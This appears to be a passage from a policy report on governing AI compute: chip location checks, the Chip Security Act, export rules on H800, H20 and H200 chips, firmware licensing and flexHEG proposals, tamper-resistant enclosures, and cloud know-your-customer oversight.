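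Keeping the registry accurate would be hard, because a chip may change hands several times after its designer sells it. CNAS suggested in 2025 that BIS require notice of every export, re-export and change of ownership for controlled AI chips. CSET would make a single body responsible for knowing where each chip belongs and checking it, however often it changes hands. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. CSET also wants a third party certified by BIS to run the landmark and reporting servers, to avoid conflicts of interest.

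Nvidia's own system does not yet have that independence. The company announced a monitoring tool called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 and included it in an expanded export-compliance programme on 30 November 2026. Neoclouds (newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States will have to use the tool, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). It estimates chips' locations from server telemetry and communication delays and already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, according to *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026).

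That system is already in use, but it covers only about one in 200 of the AI chips that Epoch AI counted worldwide. Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia has given no start date for the requirement. The requirement applies to cloud companies that Nvidia already knows about, so it might not cover a shell company that resells its servers and never claims to run a cloud.

Even a complete registry with perfect timing would not address remote access. A Chinese company can rent a chip in Malaysia, and a location check will correctly place the chip in Malaysia. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* therefore treats checks on the user and on the purpose of the computing as separate categories from location checks.

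### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require checks on where exported AI chips are. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version on 26 March 2026. The committee's text is much looser than BISI's description of the bill, which says it replaces reliance on licensing paperwork with trackers on the chips.

According to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the Act defines a "chip security mechanism" as software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. The definition includes periodic on-site audits or inventories and ping-based verification. The Commerce Department chooses among about four options. Within a year of enactment, it must require covered chips sent abroad to have a mechanism that can reliably show whether they have been diverted. This duty applies only "to the maximum extent practicable",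 using techniques that are feasible and appropriate on the day the Act becomes law.

Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that the May 2025 version had shorter deadlines and that "periodic" audits need not be random. The second objection is persuasive, because an audit on a predictable date would give smugglers time to set up decoys. But the flexible wording has a practical purpose. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, points out that on-site audits let air-gapped data centres comply while staying offline.

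Opponents have also warned that the Act would put remote controls into American chips. Nvidia's slogan is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the bill forbids these mechanisms, but the clause it quotes, from an earlier version, says only that the Act may not be read as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The clause would not stop a company from installing one voluntarily.

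The kill-switch objection has little force against ping-based checks themselves, because a system that only times replies doesn't need to disable anything. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) raises a more serious objection, which is that tracking would give intruders more places to try to break in. Landmarks have to exchange messages with chips in sensitive data centres, and anyone who stole the registry would learn where much of the world's AI hardware is. R Street also complains that Congress has barely debated the measure because it is included in a defence bill.

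The industry made its main technical objection in March 2026, when the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But in November, Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately responded to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

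Foster said they never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation. A cosponsor's memory of a private conversation would be weak evidence on its own. But Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, says developers have demonstrated delay-based verification on H100s, and Nvidia is now preparing to require a tool that uses communication delays. The claim that the method is infeasible has become hard to defend, though it is still partly true that the method is untested, because neither the demonstration nor the announcement shows how it performs against an owner determined to defeat it.

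The distinction could matter legally, because Commerce can require ping-based checks if it accepts that they are feasible when the Act takes effect. If the industry persuades it that they are not, audits or a company's own written assurances may be enough.

In July 2026, lawmakers moved to add the Chip Security Act and two other export-control bills to the annual defence bill, and Beijing denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott first signalled his support on 3 December, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026). Faisal (2026) reported on 4 December in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's was the last approval the three bills needed to join the package.

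Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act's prospects are good, although neither chamber has voted on the final package yet. According to Faisal, the Act would direct Commerce to require "location tracking or inventory monitoring". The second option would let Commerce require only something close to the inventory tools that CSET rejected as insecure.

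## Chips sold with limits built in

A location check does not change what a chip can do, but a maker can also sell chips that are deliberately worse at some kind of work. In 2021 Nvidia sold a gaming card designed to slow down when used to mine cryptocurrency, and in 2023 it sold a chip for China with slower links to satisfy the US export rule. Both products went on general sale, so there is a record of what happened to the limits.

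### Slower links for the Chinese market

The export rule of October 2022 applied only to chips that reached 4,800 on BIS's scale of computing speed and whose links to other chips carried at least 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) over all inputs and outputs, according to Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). Nvidia slowed the links and left the computing speed for AI almost unchanged. It reduced the A100's 600 GB/s to 400 in the A800, Tom's Hardware reported. It also reduced the H100's 900 GB/s to 400 in the H800.

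Link speed matters because a large model does not fit in one chip's memory. Developers spread it over many chips, which then exchange intermediate results throughout each training step. Let A be the time a step spends computing and B the time it spends moving data. If the chips wait for the data, the step takes

T = A + B

Suppose an H100 computes for 90 milliseconds and exchanges data for 10. The H800's links are 2.25 times slower, so the exchange takes 22.5 milliseconds and the whole step takes 112.5 instead of 100. But if the chips can compute on one batch of data while they send another, the step takes only as long as the slower of the two activities:

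T = max(A, B)

Both chips now need 90 milliseconds, so the slower link adds no time. How much the limit slows training therefore depends on the software as well as the chip.

### What DeepSeek did with the H800

The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in 2.788 million chip-hours, according to its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). That is about 57 days if every chip ran continuously. DeepSeek puts the cost at $5.6 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour and excluding earlier research and experiments. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 30.84 million hours on H100s and performed no better than V3, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), which also notes that some people doubt DeepSeek's numbers.

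The rule C = 6ND provides a check on DeepSeek's reported chip-hours. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them per token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule therefore gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, the figure Rahman lists, which works out to about 340 trillion operations per second per chip during the main training stage. Meta's reported figures for Llama give almost exactly the same rate per H100, so DeepSeek's chip-hours are plausible and its chips were not unusually productive. Most of the saving came from the model's design, which needs about a tenth as much arithmetic per token as Llama.

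However, the equal rates make the H800 look better than it is, because DeepSeek did most of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which in theory doubles a chip's speed compared with the usual 16 bits. A developer with H100s and the same software might have finished sooner.

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek designed its system around the slower links. Nvidia had slowed the links between the eight chips inside each server. To compensate, DeepSeek gave each server eight fast network cards for traffic to other servers. During training it also avoided tensor parallelism, a method that splits single calculations across several chips and works poorly when the links between them are slow.

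DeepSeek adapted the model too. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many small sub-networks, called experts. The engineers spread 256 experts across eight servers and sent each token to eight experts. If those eight experts were all on different servers, the token would have to cross the network eight times. DeepSeek restricted each token to experts on at most four servers, which halved the maximum number of crossings, and used the links inside each server to pass copies to the chosen experts there.

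Even so, moving data took about as long as computing. If the chips had waited for the data, each step would have taken about twice as long. DeepSeek developed a scheduling method, DualPipe, that overlapped the two and hid nearly all of the delay. However, 20 of the 132 processor blocks on each chip had to handle communication instead of training the model. Some of that work would have been necessary on H100s as well.

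DeepSeek thus made up for the limited specification with other resources, including network cards, processor blocks and engineers' time. It used the H800s as Nvidia sold them, and Nvidia could lawfully export them to China until the rule changed in October 2023. The case is good evidence that users can work around a limit on one specification, but it is no evidence about whether an owner could remove the limit.

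The limited number of chips was harder to work around. DeepSeek's network design could connect 16,384 chips, but Zhao and colleagues write that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the cluster to just over 2,000. DeepSeek's chief executive has said that the ban on advanced chips, rather than money, was the company's problem.

### What the export rule measures

BIS has changed its measure several times since 2022. Most versions use total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100's TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800.

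| Date | Main limits | What they allowed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Computing speed of 4,800 together with links of 600 GB/s | H800 |
| October 2023 | TPP of 4,800, or 1,600 with a performance density of 5.92 | H20 |
| January 2026 | TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s | H200, case by case |
| November 2026 | 12 million TPP in total, per data centre or linked group, for Chinese-headquartered customers | Remote access up to about 760 H100s |

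By 2023 BIS had concluded that chips like the H800 could "provide nearly comparable AI model training capability" (quoted by CSET), so it dropped the link-speed test. It also wanted to stop buyers from replacing one fast chip with several slower ones. Lowering the TPP limit to 1,600 would have done that, but would also have covered old data-centre chips and gaming cards. BIS therefore added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, and applied the lower limit only to chips "designed or marketed" for data centres.

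A maker can still design a compliant chip for China, but the density limit makes the chip expensive to produce because it has to use a lot of silicon for little computing power. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 2,000 needs a full licence if its area is 338 square millimetres or less. It falls under a lighter procedure if its area is above that but no more than 625 square millimetres, and it is free of both requirements only if it is larger still.

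Rhodium Group's *All In US Places a Big Bet with October 17 Controls* (2023) interpreted the revision as a signal to chip designers not to make such products, because "The rules will catch up." Nvidia still made one, the H20. It limited the chip's computing speed, since link speed was no longer part of the test. Tang and Tran describe the H20 as an estimated six times less powerful than the H200, whereas the H800, designed under the 2022 rules, had kept almost all of the H100's speed for AI. By that comparison, the 2023 rules were far more restrictive, although even the H20 needed a licence for part of 2025.

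In December 2025, President Trump loosened the limits by allowing H200 sales to China in exchange for a 25% fee, according to JD Supra. The following month, BIS put the decision into a rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which set a TPP limit more than four times the 2023 figure. The rule also caps a product's shipments to China at half the number sold for use in the United States. Before export, an independent American laboratory must test a sample of the chips to confirm their specifications.

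Tang and Tran cite an estimate that Chinese companies could buy just under a million H200s on these terms. The companies have received far fewer because Beijing restricted the imports. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then told investors, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them.

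The latest measure applies to a whole data centre, because companies can rent chips they are not allowed to import. Under a rule published on 19 November 2026, an exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or a few other places, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres linked to work as one count together towards this limit. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s would provide about 2.7 times the limit. This version does address total processing power, which DeepSeek found hardest to replace, but it depends on what the exporter knows about a data centre's customers.

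### The cryptocurrency limiter

Nvidia's earlier limit was meant to discourage cryptocurrency miners from buying graphics cards intended for gamers, and was unrelated to export rules. Miners earn money by running a fixed formula over and over, which graphics cards do well. On 18 February 2021, Nvidia announced in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) that its new RTX 3060 would mine Ethereum, a leading cryptocurrency, at about half speed. Nvidia also launched a separate line of chips for miners, so it had its own commercial reasons to want the limit to work.

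The card's driver, the software that controls it, checked for specific attributes of the Ethereum mining algorithm and slowed the card when it found them. The limiter responded only to that algorithm and close relatives, so other kinds of mining ran at full speed, according to ITPro's *Nvidia's RTX 3060 GPU will self-throttle if used for crypto mining*.

AnandTech's *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* warned that miners would need to break only one driver to remove the limit from every card. Nvidia's head of public relations for the product replied that the limiter was "not just a driver thing", because the driver, chip and firmware checked one another in a way that prevented its removal (TechPowerUp, 2021).

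The card went on sale on 25 February. In mid-March, Nvidia admitted that it had released a developer driver containing internal code that removed the limiter in some configurations, according to Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again*. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle* reported that Nvidia introduced a revised limiter for cards shipped from mid-May and blocked those cards from using the faulty driver. The change did not affect cards already sold.

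The episode provides little evidence of how well the checks between driver, chip and firmware would have resisted an attacker, because Nvidia itself released the driver that got past them. It does show that a limit enforced by software is only as reliable as the maker's control over its own releases. One mistaken release affected many cards at once, and Nvidia could not take it back from people who had already downloaded it.

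### Limiting a quantity and recognising a workload

A chip's built-in limit can apply to every workload or only to certain ones, and the two kinds fail in different ways. The H800 moved data more slowly whatever its owner ran on it, while the RTX 3060 slowed down only when its driver classified the workload as Ethereum mining.

A limit on a physical quantity can be enforced without judging what the user is doing. A laboratory can measure link speed or TPP before a chip leaves the country, as the January 2026 rule requires, and the result does not depend on the customer's honesty. The rule's conditions on use, such as keeping out unauthorised remote users, are much harder to check once the chips are in China, as Tang and Tran point out. The drawback of a physical limit is that it affects all users alike. A climate researcher with H800s gets the same slow links as an AI developer, who may have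 more engineers to work around them.

A limit that slows only the workloads it recognises can spare lawful users, which is why Nvidia chose one, and gamers kept the full speed of their cards. But such a limit can also slow lawful work by mistake, and it does not affect work that the software fails to recognise. Miners of other currencies did not need to evade Nvidia's limiter, because their algorithms were not on its list.

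Ethereum mining was also an unusually easy workload to recognise. The algorithm was public, and miners could not replace it because the network would have rejected their results. AI training has no fixed form. DeepSeek changed the number format, the order of operations and the way data moved between chips within one project, purely for speed. A chip that slowed down only for AI training, or a sensor monitoring it from outside, would have to recognise all of those variations, and a developer trying to hide could invent more.

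## Licences that a chip must hold to run

A chip can limit AI training without recognising it, by counting how long it has been running, whatever the work, and stopping when its allowance runs out. The owner must then ask a regulator for a new licence, which the regulator can refuse if the chip has gone missing or the owner has broken the rules. Kulp and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, were among the first to propose this scheme, called offline licensing, in January 2024. A few months later, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) set out a version that a maker could add to existing chips through a firmware update.

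### The licence and the meter

Petrie's licence is a small file containing the chip's identity number, the licence's own number, and an allowance of clock cycles (ticks of the chip's internal clock). The regulator signs the file with a private key, and the chip's firmware contains the matching public key.

1. When it starts up, it checks that the maker signed its firmware and looks in its memory for a licence.
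2. It checks that the licence names this chip, that the licence number is higher than any it has used before, that the allowance is a sensible number, and that the regulator's signature is genuine.
3. If the licence passes, the chip records the number as used and adds the allowance to its meter. If no licence passes, it refuses to compute and asks for one.
4. The meter counts down with every clock cycle. At zero the chip halts and looks for another licence.

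The chip's identity number prevents an owner from using one licence on thousands of chips, and the rising licence number prevents the owner from using it twice. The chips don't need a live connection. The owner of an air-gapped data centre can email a list of chips to the regulator and carry the licences in by hand.

Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and the aim was only to switch chips on or off. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, list quantities that would track training more closely, such as arithmetic operations, memory traffic and energy. In RAND's version, as Ansari describes it, a chip whose licence has expired keeps 1% of its performance instead of stopping. Intel already sells Intel On Demand, which unlocks chip features in a similar way.

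### How long a diverted chip keeps working

Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 clock cycles. If a chip runs at two billion cycles per second, the licence lasts

t = 10^15 / (2 × 10^9) = 500,000 seconds

or about 5.8 days. Suppose a company in Malaysia receives four such licences at a time for each chip. Two days into the first, it unplugs the chip and ships it to Shenzhen. Under Petrie's design a chip loses the rest of its current licence when the power goes off, so it arrives with three unused licences and can run for another 17 days. A month in a crate makes no difference, because the licences count running time and carry no expiry date.

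Three licences would let a chip run for seventeen days, which may be too long. The 2,400 H100s in the smuggling order described earlier would need about ten days at half their peak speed to reach 10^24 FLOP, where the treaty draft's ban begins. With three licences each, they could finish the run about a week before the licences ran out, but with one they would stop at about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Petrie suggests that regulators issue new licences only after a chip attests that it has used the old ones. Lawful owners will still want a few spares, since a late licence would interrupt their training runs.

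Memory also limits how short a licence can be. The chip has to record used licences somewhere its owner cannot rewrite, and Petrie proposes the one-way memory that already stores firmware version numbers. That memory may have only tens or hundreds of unused bits. If each licence takes one bit and 100 are free, a chip with a four-year working life needs licences of at least 15 days, and longer ones if restarts waste some licences. The chip could avoid this limit by sending the regulator a new random number to sign each time, but this would make the system more complicated.

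None of these periods begins until the regulator learns that the chip has moved. If the company keeps applying as though the chip were still in Malaysia, and the regulator keeps approving, the chip will run in Shenzhen indefinitely. Licensing therefore relies on location checks or inspections to discover the diversion. Once a diversion is discovered, licensing would let BIS act on it even after the chip has reached China, which BIS cannot do now.

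### Fixed sets of chips

A regulator concerned about large training runs could instead limit how many chips work together. Kulp and colleagues call their version a fixed set, in which chips exchange data at high speed only within a pre-approved group, or pod, and have slow connections to everything outside it.

Ansari describes a proposal from a BIS request for comment to keep traffic between the pod and the outside below 1 GB/s. The H100's fast links carry 900 GB/s, so an exchange that takes 10 milliseconds inside the pod would take nine seconds across its edge. DeepSeek hid the delay from links that were 2.25 times slower than the H100's. The same technique could not hide the delay from links 900 times slower, but developers now have distributed training methods that exchange data far less often. Ansari found no study of which speed limit would prevent frontier training and still permit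 ordinary scientific computing.

O'Gara and colleagues describe a more adjustable version in their report on an August 2024 workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers. Each chip would check the identity of every chip it exchanges data with, and only the regulator could change the maximum number of those chips. Designers could enforce this by encrypting the traffic and giving the keys only to approved chips. In *Part II*, a technical report on a related proposal, Petrie and Aarne (2025) estimate that encrypting everything on an H100's fast links would take about 3% of its computing power.

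Chips in large clusters fail regularly, so a pod also needs a secure way to admit replacements. O'Gara and colleagues identify a more serious weakness, which is that an evader might be able to join two pods by defeating the limits on only a few chips, whereas it has to defeat a licence on every chip it wants to run. Chips in a fixed set may therefore need stronger physical protection than licensed chips do.

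### A processor that checks agreed rules

The broadest proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) required that nobody be able to bypass the check, even by sophisticated physical tampering, without permanently destroying the chip, and that decision-makers be able to change the rules without changing the hardware.

Petrie and Aarne divide the system into two parts. A guarantee processor monitors the AI chip and checks whether its work complies with the current rules, and a secure enclosure protects both from tampering. In their preferred design, all data entering or leaving the AI chip must pass through a point that the guarantee processor controls. The processor can then sign a certificate that a training run stayed below, say, 10^24 FLOP, without revealing the model or its data. To do this, it has to follow the traffic between chips, because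 any single chip in a large run appears to be doing standard matrix multiplication.

A flexHEG's rules can be updated, but only if enough of the parties named in advance approve. It could enforce a licence this year and a limit on cluster size next year. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) calls for a fully open-source design so that rival governments could inspect it before trusting it.

Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready by 2027, in time for the largest data-centre construction. They estimate that makers would need one to four years to add it to all leading chip designs, and that older chips would remain useful at the frontier for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If a maker started in December 2026, its older chips would stop being useful at the frontier between 2030 and 2034. Replacing the network card that connects a server to its cluster would be faster, and another company could make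 the card. But an attacker could separate the card from the AI chip more easily than a built-in part.

### What exists and what a treaty needs

Ansari rates each of the 20 mechanisms in the catalogue on a four-point scale.

| Rating | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working prototypes or products exist | Cloud billing records, export controls, physical inspection |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Software location checks, chip registries |
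| Requires R&D | Plausible, but without a working prototype | FLOP counters an owner cannot falsify, hardware-enforced licences, off-switches, flexHEG |
| Speculative | A concept with no clear route to a product | Fixed sets enforced by the chip, training runs that several governments must approve cryptographically |

The mechanisms that best suit a treaty between rivals are mostly in the lower half of the table. A national regulator can use cloud records and identity checks because it has legal power over the companies that keep them. An international inspectorate has no such power, so it needs evidence that a hostile government cannot falsify. Physical inspection and controls on chipmaking equipment are exceptions, since Ansari also considers them a strong fit for a treaty and governments can use both now.

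The ratings are one author's reading of the literature, without a formal survey of experts. They seem to conflict with Petrie's estimate that a robust firmware version of licensing would take about six months to develop and could reach chips within a year, mainly because the two assume different attackers. Petrie's version is meant to stop owners who cannot physically attack thousands of chips, while Ansari's rating is for licensing enforced by the hardware itself.

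### When the owner is the attacker

Nvidia built the H100's security features to protect cloud customers from one another. According to RAND's report, as quoted by Ansari, these features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". Petrie and Aarne add that Nvidia does not claim its confidential computing can resist sophisticated tampering. Academic researchers published physical attacks on confidential-computing systems in 2025, and Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to resist such attacks.

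A successful attack on one chip would not defeat the whole scheme. What matters is the cost per chip,

c = F / n + v

where F is the one-time cost of developing the attack, n is the number of chips, and v is the cost of applying it to each one. Suppose a laboratory spends $10 million on development and $1,000 on each of 2,400 chips. The cost is then about $5,200 per chip, roughly a tenth of what the smuggler's customer paid for each H100. Chinese buyers already pay a much larger premium for smuggled servers, so many would probably pay that too. At $100,000 per chip, almost nobody would.

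Petrie's case for licensing depends on it being expensive to defeat the licence on each chip. It might be, because physical attacks may need expensive equipment and may not work reliably on thousands of chips. Ansari considers it economically implausible even for a state to edit thousands of chips one by one, and worries more about a state inserting a weakness at the factory. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, but say the cost per device is difficult to estimate. That cost is also likely to fall during a chip's life, since O'Gara and colleagues report that the necessary laboratory equipment is getting cheaper.

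A software flaw is worse because it can reduce v almost to zero. Nvidia's faulty driver for the mining limiter had this effect. A chip can refuse firmware older than the version it last recorded, but an owner who never installs a newer version can keep using the flawed one indefinitely. Petrie recommends outside testing and rewards for researchers who find flaws.

The damage from a stolen key varies just as much. An owner with one chip's device key could forge that chip's reports about its licence use. A thief with the regulator's private key could issue licences for every chip, and a thief with the maker's signing key could sign firmware that has no licence check.

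Imperfect protection may still discourage smuggling. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) presents firmware controls as a way to supplement export rules by reducing the expected number of smuggled chips that work. A ban on large training runs would need firmware controls, like export controls, to fail far less often.

### Tamper sensors and false alarms

The protection a chip needs depends on whether its owner cares about getting caught. Tamper-evident seals can deter a government that wants to appear compliant, but not one that has openly abandoned an agreement. For that case, Petrie and Aarne propose an enclosure that detects a break-in and permanently disables the chip before the attacker can reach it.

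One kind of tamper sensor is a mesh of fine conductors in the enclosure wall, whose electrical properties change when someone cuts or drills it. Others detect changes in temperature, radiation or how radio waves travel inside the box. A battery keeps the sensors working when the main power is off. IBM and a company called Private Machines sell four security devices with the highest US government rating for this kind of protection. Nobody has publicly broken them, although researchers did break an older IBM model. An AI chip is harder to enclose because it can give off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which the enclosure has to release without giving an attacker's tools a way in.

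A false alarm from the sensors can also destroy a lawful owner's chips. If a data centre had 100,000 chips, each in its own enclosure, and each enclosure had a one in 1,000 chance of a false alarm per year, it would lose 100 chips a year, or one every three to four days. At $50,000 a chip, it would lose $5 million a year, or 0.1% of the chips' total value, but each false alarm could also interrupt a training run. O'Gara and colleagues warn that even very rare false alarms become an operational problem in clusters of thousands of chips. Petrie and Aarne make it a design goal to keep false alarms rare, but give no target rate.

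Better protection can mean more false alarms. Petrie and Aarne suggest a network of sensors that can each trigger the response alone, so that an attacker cannot defeat the system by disabling one. If each of k sensors has a small chance p of a false alarm, the enclosure's chance is about

1 − (1 − p)^k ≈ kp

Ten sensors produce about ten times as many false alarms as one. Requiring two sensors to agree would remove most of these, but an attack that only one sensor could detect would go unanswered. A single event, such as a cooling failure, could also set off many sensors at once and disable a large part of a data centre.

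Petrie's licensing design allows a milder response. If the chip's meters give conflicting readings, it discards the rest of the current licence. A lawful owner would lose a few days' allowance and could apply for more, but an attacker also keeps a working chip and can try again.

### The off-switch objection

Even a secure design would not cover the AI chips already in use, and O'Gara and colleagues warn that makers add more unprotected chips every month. Petrie proposes making the firmware update a condition of the warranty or of favourable treatment for future exports. That would persuade companies that plan to buy more chips legally, but not smugglers. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest that instruments outside the chip might cover older hardware, but leave open whether these would work in every case. Waiting for the old chips to become obsolete would help with limits at the frontier, but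 much less with a ban whose threshold is as low as the treaty draft's.

A licensed chip contains the kind of kill switch that Nvidia rejects in its slogan. O'Gara and colleagues point out that an authority able to stop the world's AI chips would attract attackers who wanted to disrupt lawful work. Offline licensing limits this danger because nobody can send a command that stops a chip at once. If an attacker disabled the licensing office, chips would keep running until their allowances ran out. Longer licences would give the office more time to recover, but also give smugglers more time to use diverted chips.

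Petrie suggests that several regulators, perhaps two in every three, should have to sign each licence. If k out of n governments must sign, a forger needs k keys, while n − k + 1 governments can block a licence by refusing. With three governments and two required signatures, forging a licence takes two keys and blocking it takes two refusals. A treaty between only the United States and China cannot protect against both forging and blocking. If one signature is enough, either country can license whatever it likes, and if both must sign, either can shut down the other's chips.

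Governments may reject such a system even if its cryptography is sound. In the 1990s the US National Security Agency developed the Clipper chip, which would have given US agencies access to encrypted phone calls, but concerns about privacy and security flaws kept it from wide use. Making flexHEG open-source would address suspicions of a hidden backdoor, but a country could still object to the openly stated power to disable its chips.

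Lennart Heim, a co-author of the main paper on computing power and governance, has urged caution about hardware controls. That paper called remote enforcement through hardware "highly speculative" and "unproven", as Ansari notes. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield have also warned that intrusive controls on computing could infringe civil liberties and entrench existing power. O'Gara and colleagues would restrict the mechanisms to high-end data-centre AI chips, which were less than 0.00025% of chips produced in 2023. This limit would protect people who own ordinary computers, but would do less for companies and researchers who rent AI chips and would depend on someone else's licence.

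Foreign buyers could also turn to other suppliers. In January 2024 CNAS (2024) warned that far-reaching export controls risked the "de-Americanization" of chip supply chains, and offered on-chip mechanisms as an alternative. But a chip that stops working without the US government's approval gives buyers a similar reason to switch. In December CNAS (2024) proposed exempting chips with approved security features from new export restrictions as an incentive. Petrie likewise expects that makers could sell licensed chips to customers who cannot legally buy unrestricted ones.

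This offer might appeal to companies in Malaysia or Thailand, whose purchases now need US export licences. It is less likely to work in China, which has restricted imports of H200s even though they have no such off-switch.

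## Cloud providers as gatekeepers

A cloud company can already stop a customer's computing at any time, which is the power that licensed chips are supposed to give regulators. The company keeps the chips in its own buildings, knows who pays to use them and controls their network. Several researchers have therefore proposed that governments oversee large training runs through cloud companies.

### What providers would have to do

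The idea comes from banking. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, recommended that cloud providers find out who their largest customers really are, as banks must do to prevent money laundering. The duties would begin as a customer's total computing approached a threshold, initially about the amount used to train GPT-4. The provider would then:

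1. identify the company, its directors and its beneficial owners (the people who control it or own at least a quarter of it), and check the answers against government registries;
2. ask what the computing is for, and watch for usage that does not fit the answer;
3. keep records, and report customers who match a government list of warning signs, such as unclear funding or strong ties to a country of concern;
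4. refuse service to customers whom the rules exclude.

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) also propose using providers to check what developers tell the government. For example, before giving a developer access to enough chips for a planned training run, a provider could ask for proof that the developer had reported the run.

Egan and Heim consider controls on cloud access more precise than export controls on chips. A seller cannot take back a chip once it is in China, but a cloud provider can limit how much computing a Chinese customer rents and cut it off later. They advise against banning Chinese customers altogether, because those customers would turn to Chinese or other foreign providers.

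Banking also shows what can go wrong. US regulators did not enforce their reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp increase in reports and more evasion by customers. Complying with financial crime rules cost American institutions an estimated $40.7 billion in 2022. Egan and Heim expect a cloud scheme to be far cheaper because it would cover only a few customers of a few large providers, but that is true only while the threshold stays high.

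### What a provider can see

Heim and colleagues examined providers' privacy policies and interviewed companies to find out what they already record.

| Information | Do providers have it? | Can customers falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Much of it |
| Number and type of chips, hours used | Yes, for billing | Hardly or not at all |
| Power use, traffic between servers | Yes, for maintenance | Only by changing the job, probably at some cost in speed |
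| Activity of each chip | Some providers do | Only by changing the job, probably at some cost in speed |
| Code, training data, the model itself | No | Not applicable |

The billing records are the most reliable of these, and they set an upper limit on any training run:

C ≤ n × s × t

The most computation a customer can perform is the number of rented chips multiplied by their peak speed and the rental time. A customer who rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days can perform at most 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic. Even with faster 8-bit arithmetic, the customer could not reach the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP on those chips.

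A provider cannot tell from the bill whether a customer trained one model, trained ten smaller ones or ran a finished model for its users. Heim and colleagues think providers could probably tell large-scale training from other work by its power use and network traffic, at least when the customer is not hiding it. But a provider cannot learn what data went into a model, or whether the developer ran a required safety test, without looking at the customer's code and data. Providers promise not to look, and some sell services that make it technically impossible. Confidential computing might eventually let a customer prove one such fact without revealing the rest of its code and data.

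Very large orders are easy to spot. Heim and colleagues calculate that a training run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% of peak speed. That looks too high, since the H100's usual 16-bit peak speed implies about 38,000, but few customers rent even that many.

### What US law requires

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making US cloud companies and their foreign resellers verify the identity of every foreign customer. They would also have had to report foreign customers' largest training runs, as Executive Order 14110 required. Critics said the identity checks would do little against cyberattacks and would harm privacy and American competitiveness. Commerce had only proposed the rules that would put these checks into practice, so Ansari gives the order too much credit by treating it as a working precedent for them.

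The order lost its force in January 2025, and no general reporting duty seems to have replaced it. In June 2026 two members of the House introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to Commerce, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Such a bill would probably be unnecessary if providers already had to report.

Export law leaves a wider gap because BIS does not consider cloud computing services to be exports, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). A Chinese company can therefore often legally rent chips it is barred from buying. On 12 January 2026, the House voted 369 to 22 to pass the *Remote Access Security Act*, which would give BIS authority over remote access. The bill covers foreign users who reach a controlled item "through a network connection, including the internet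 or a cloud computing service", and it applies to negligent as well as deliberate access.

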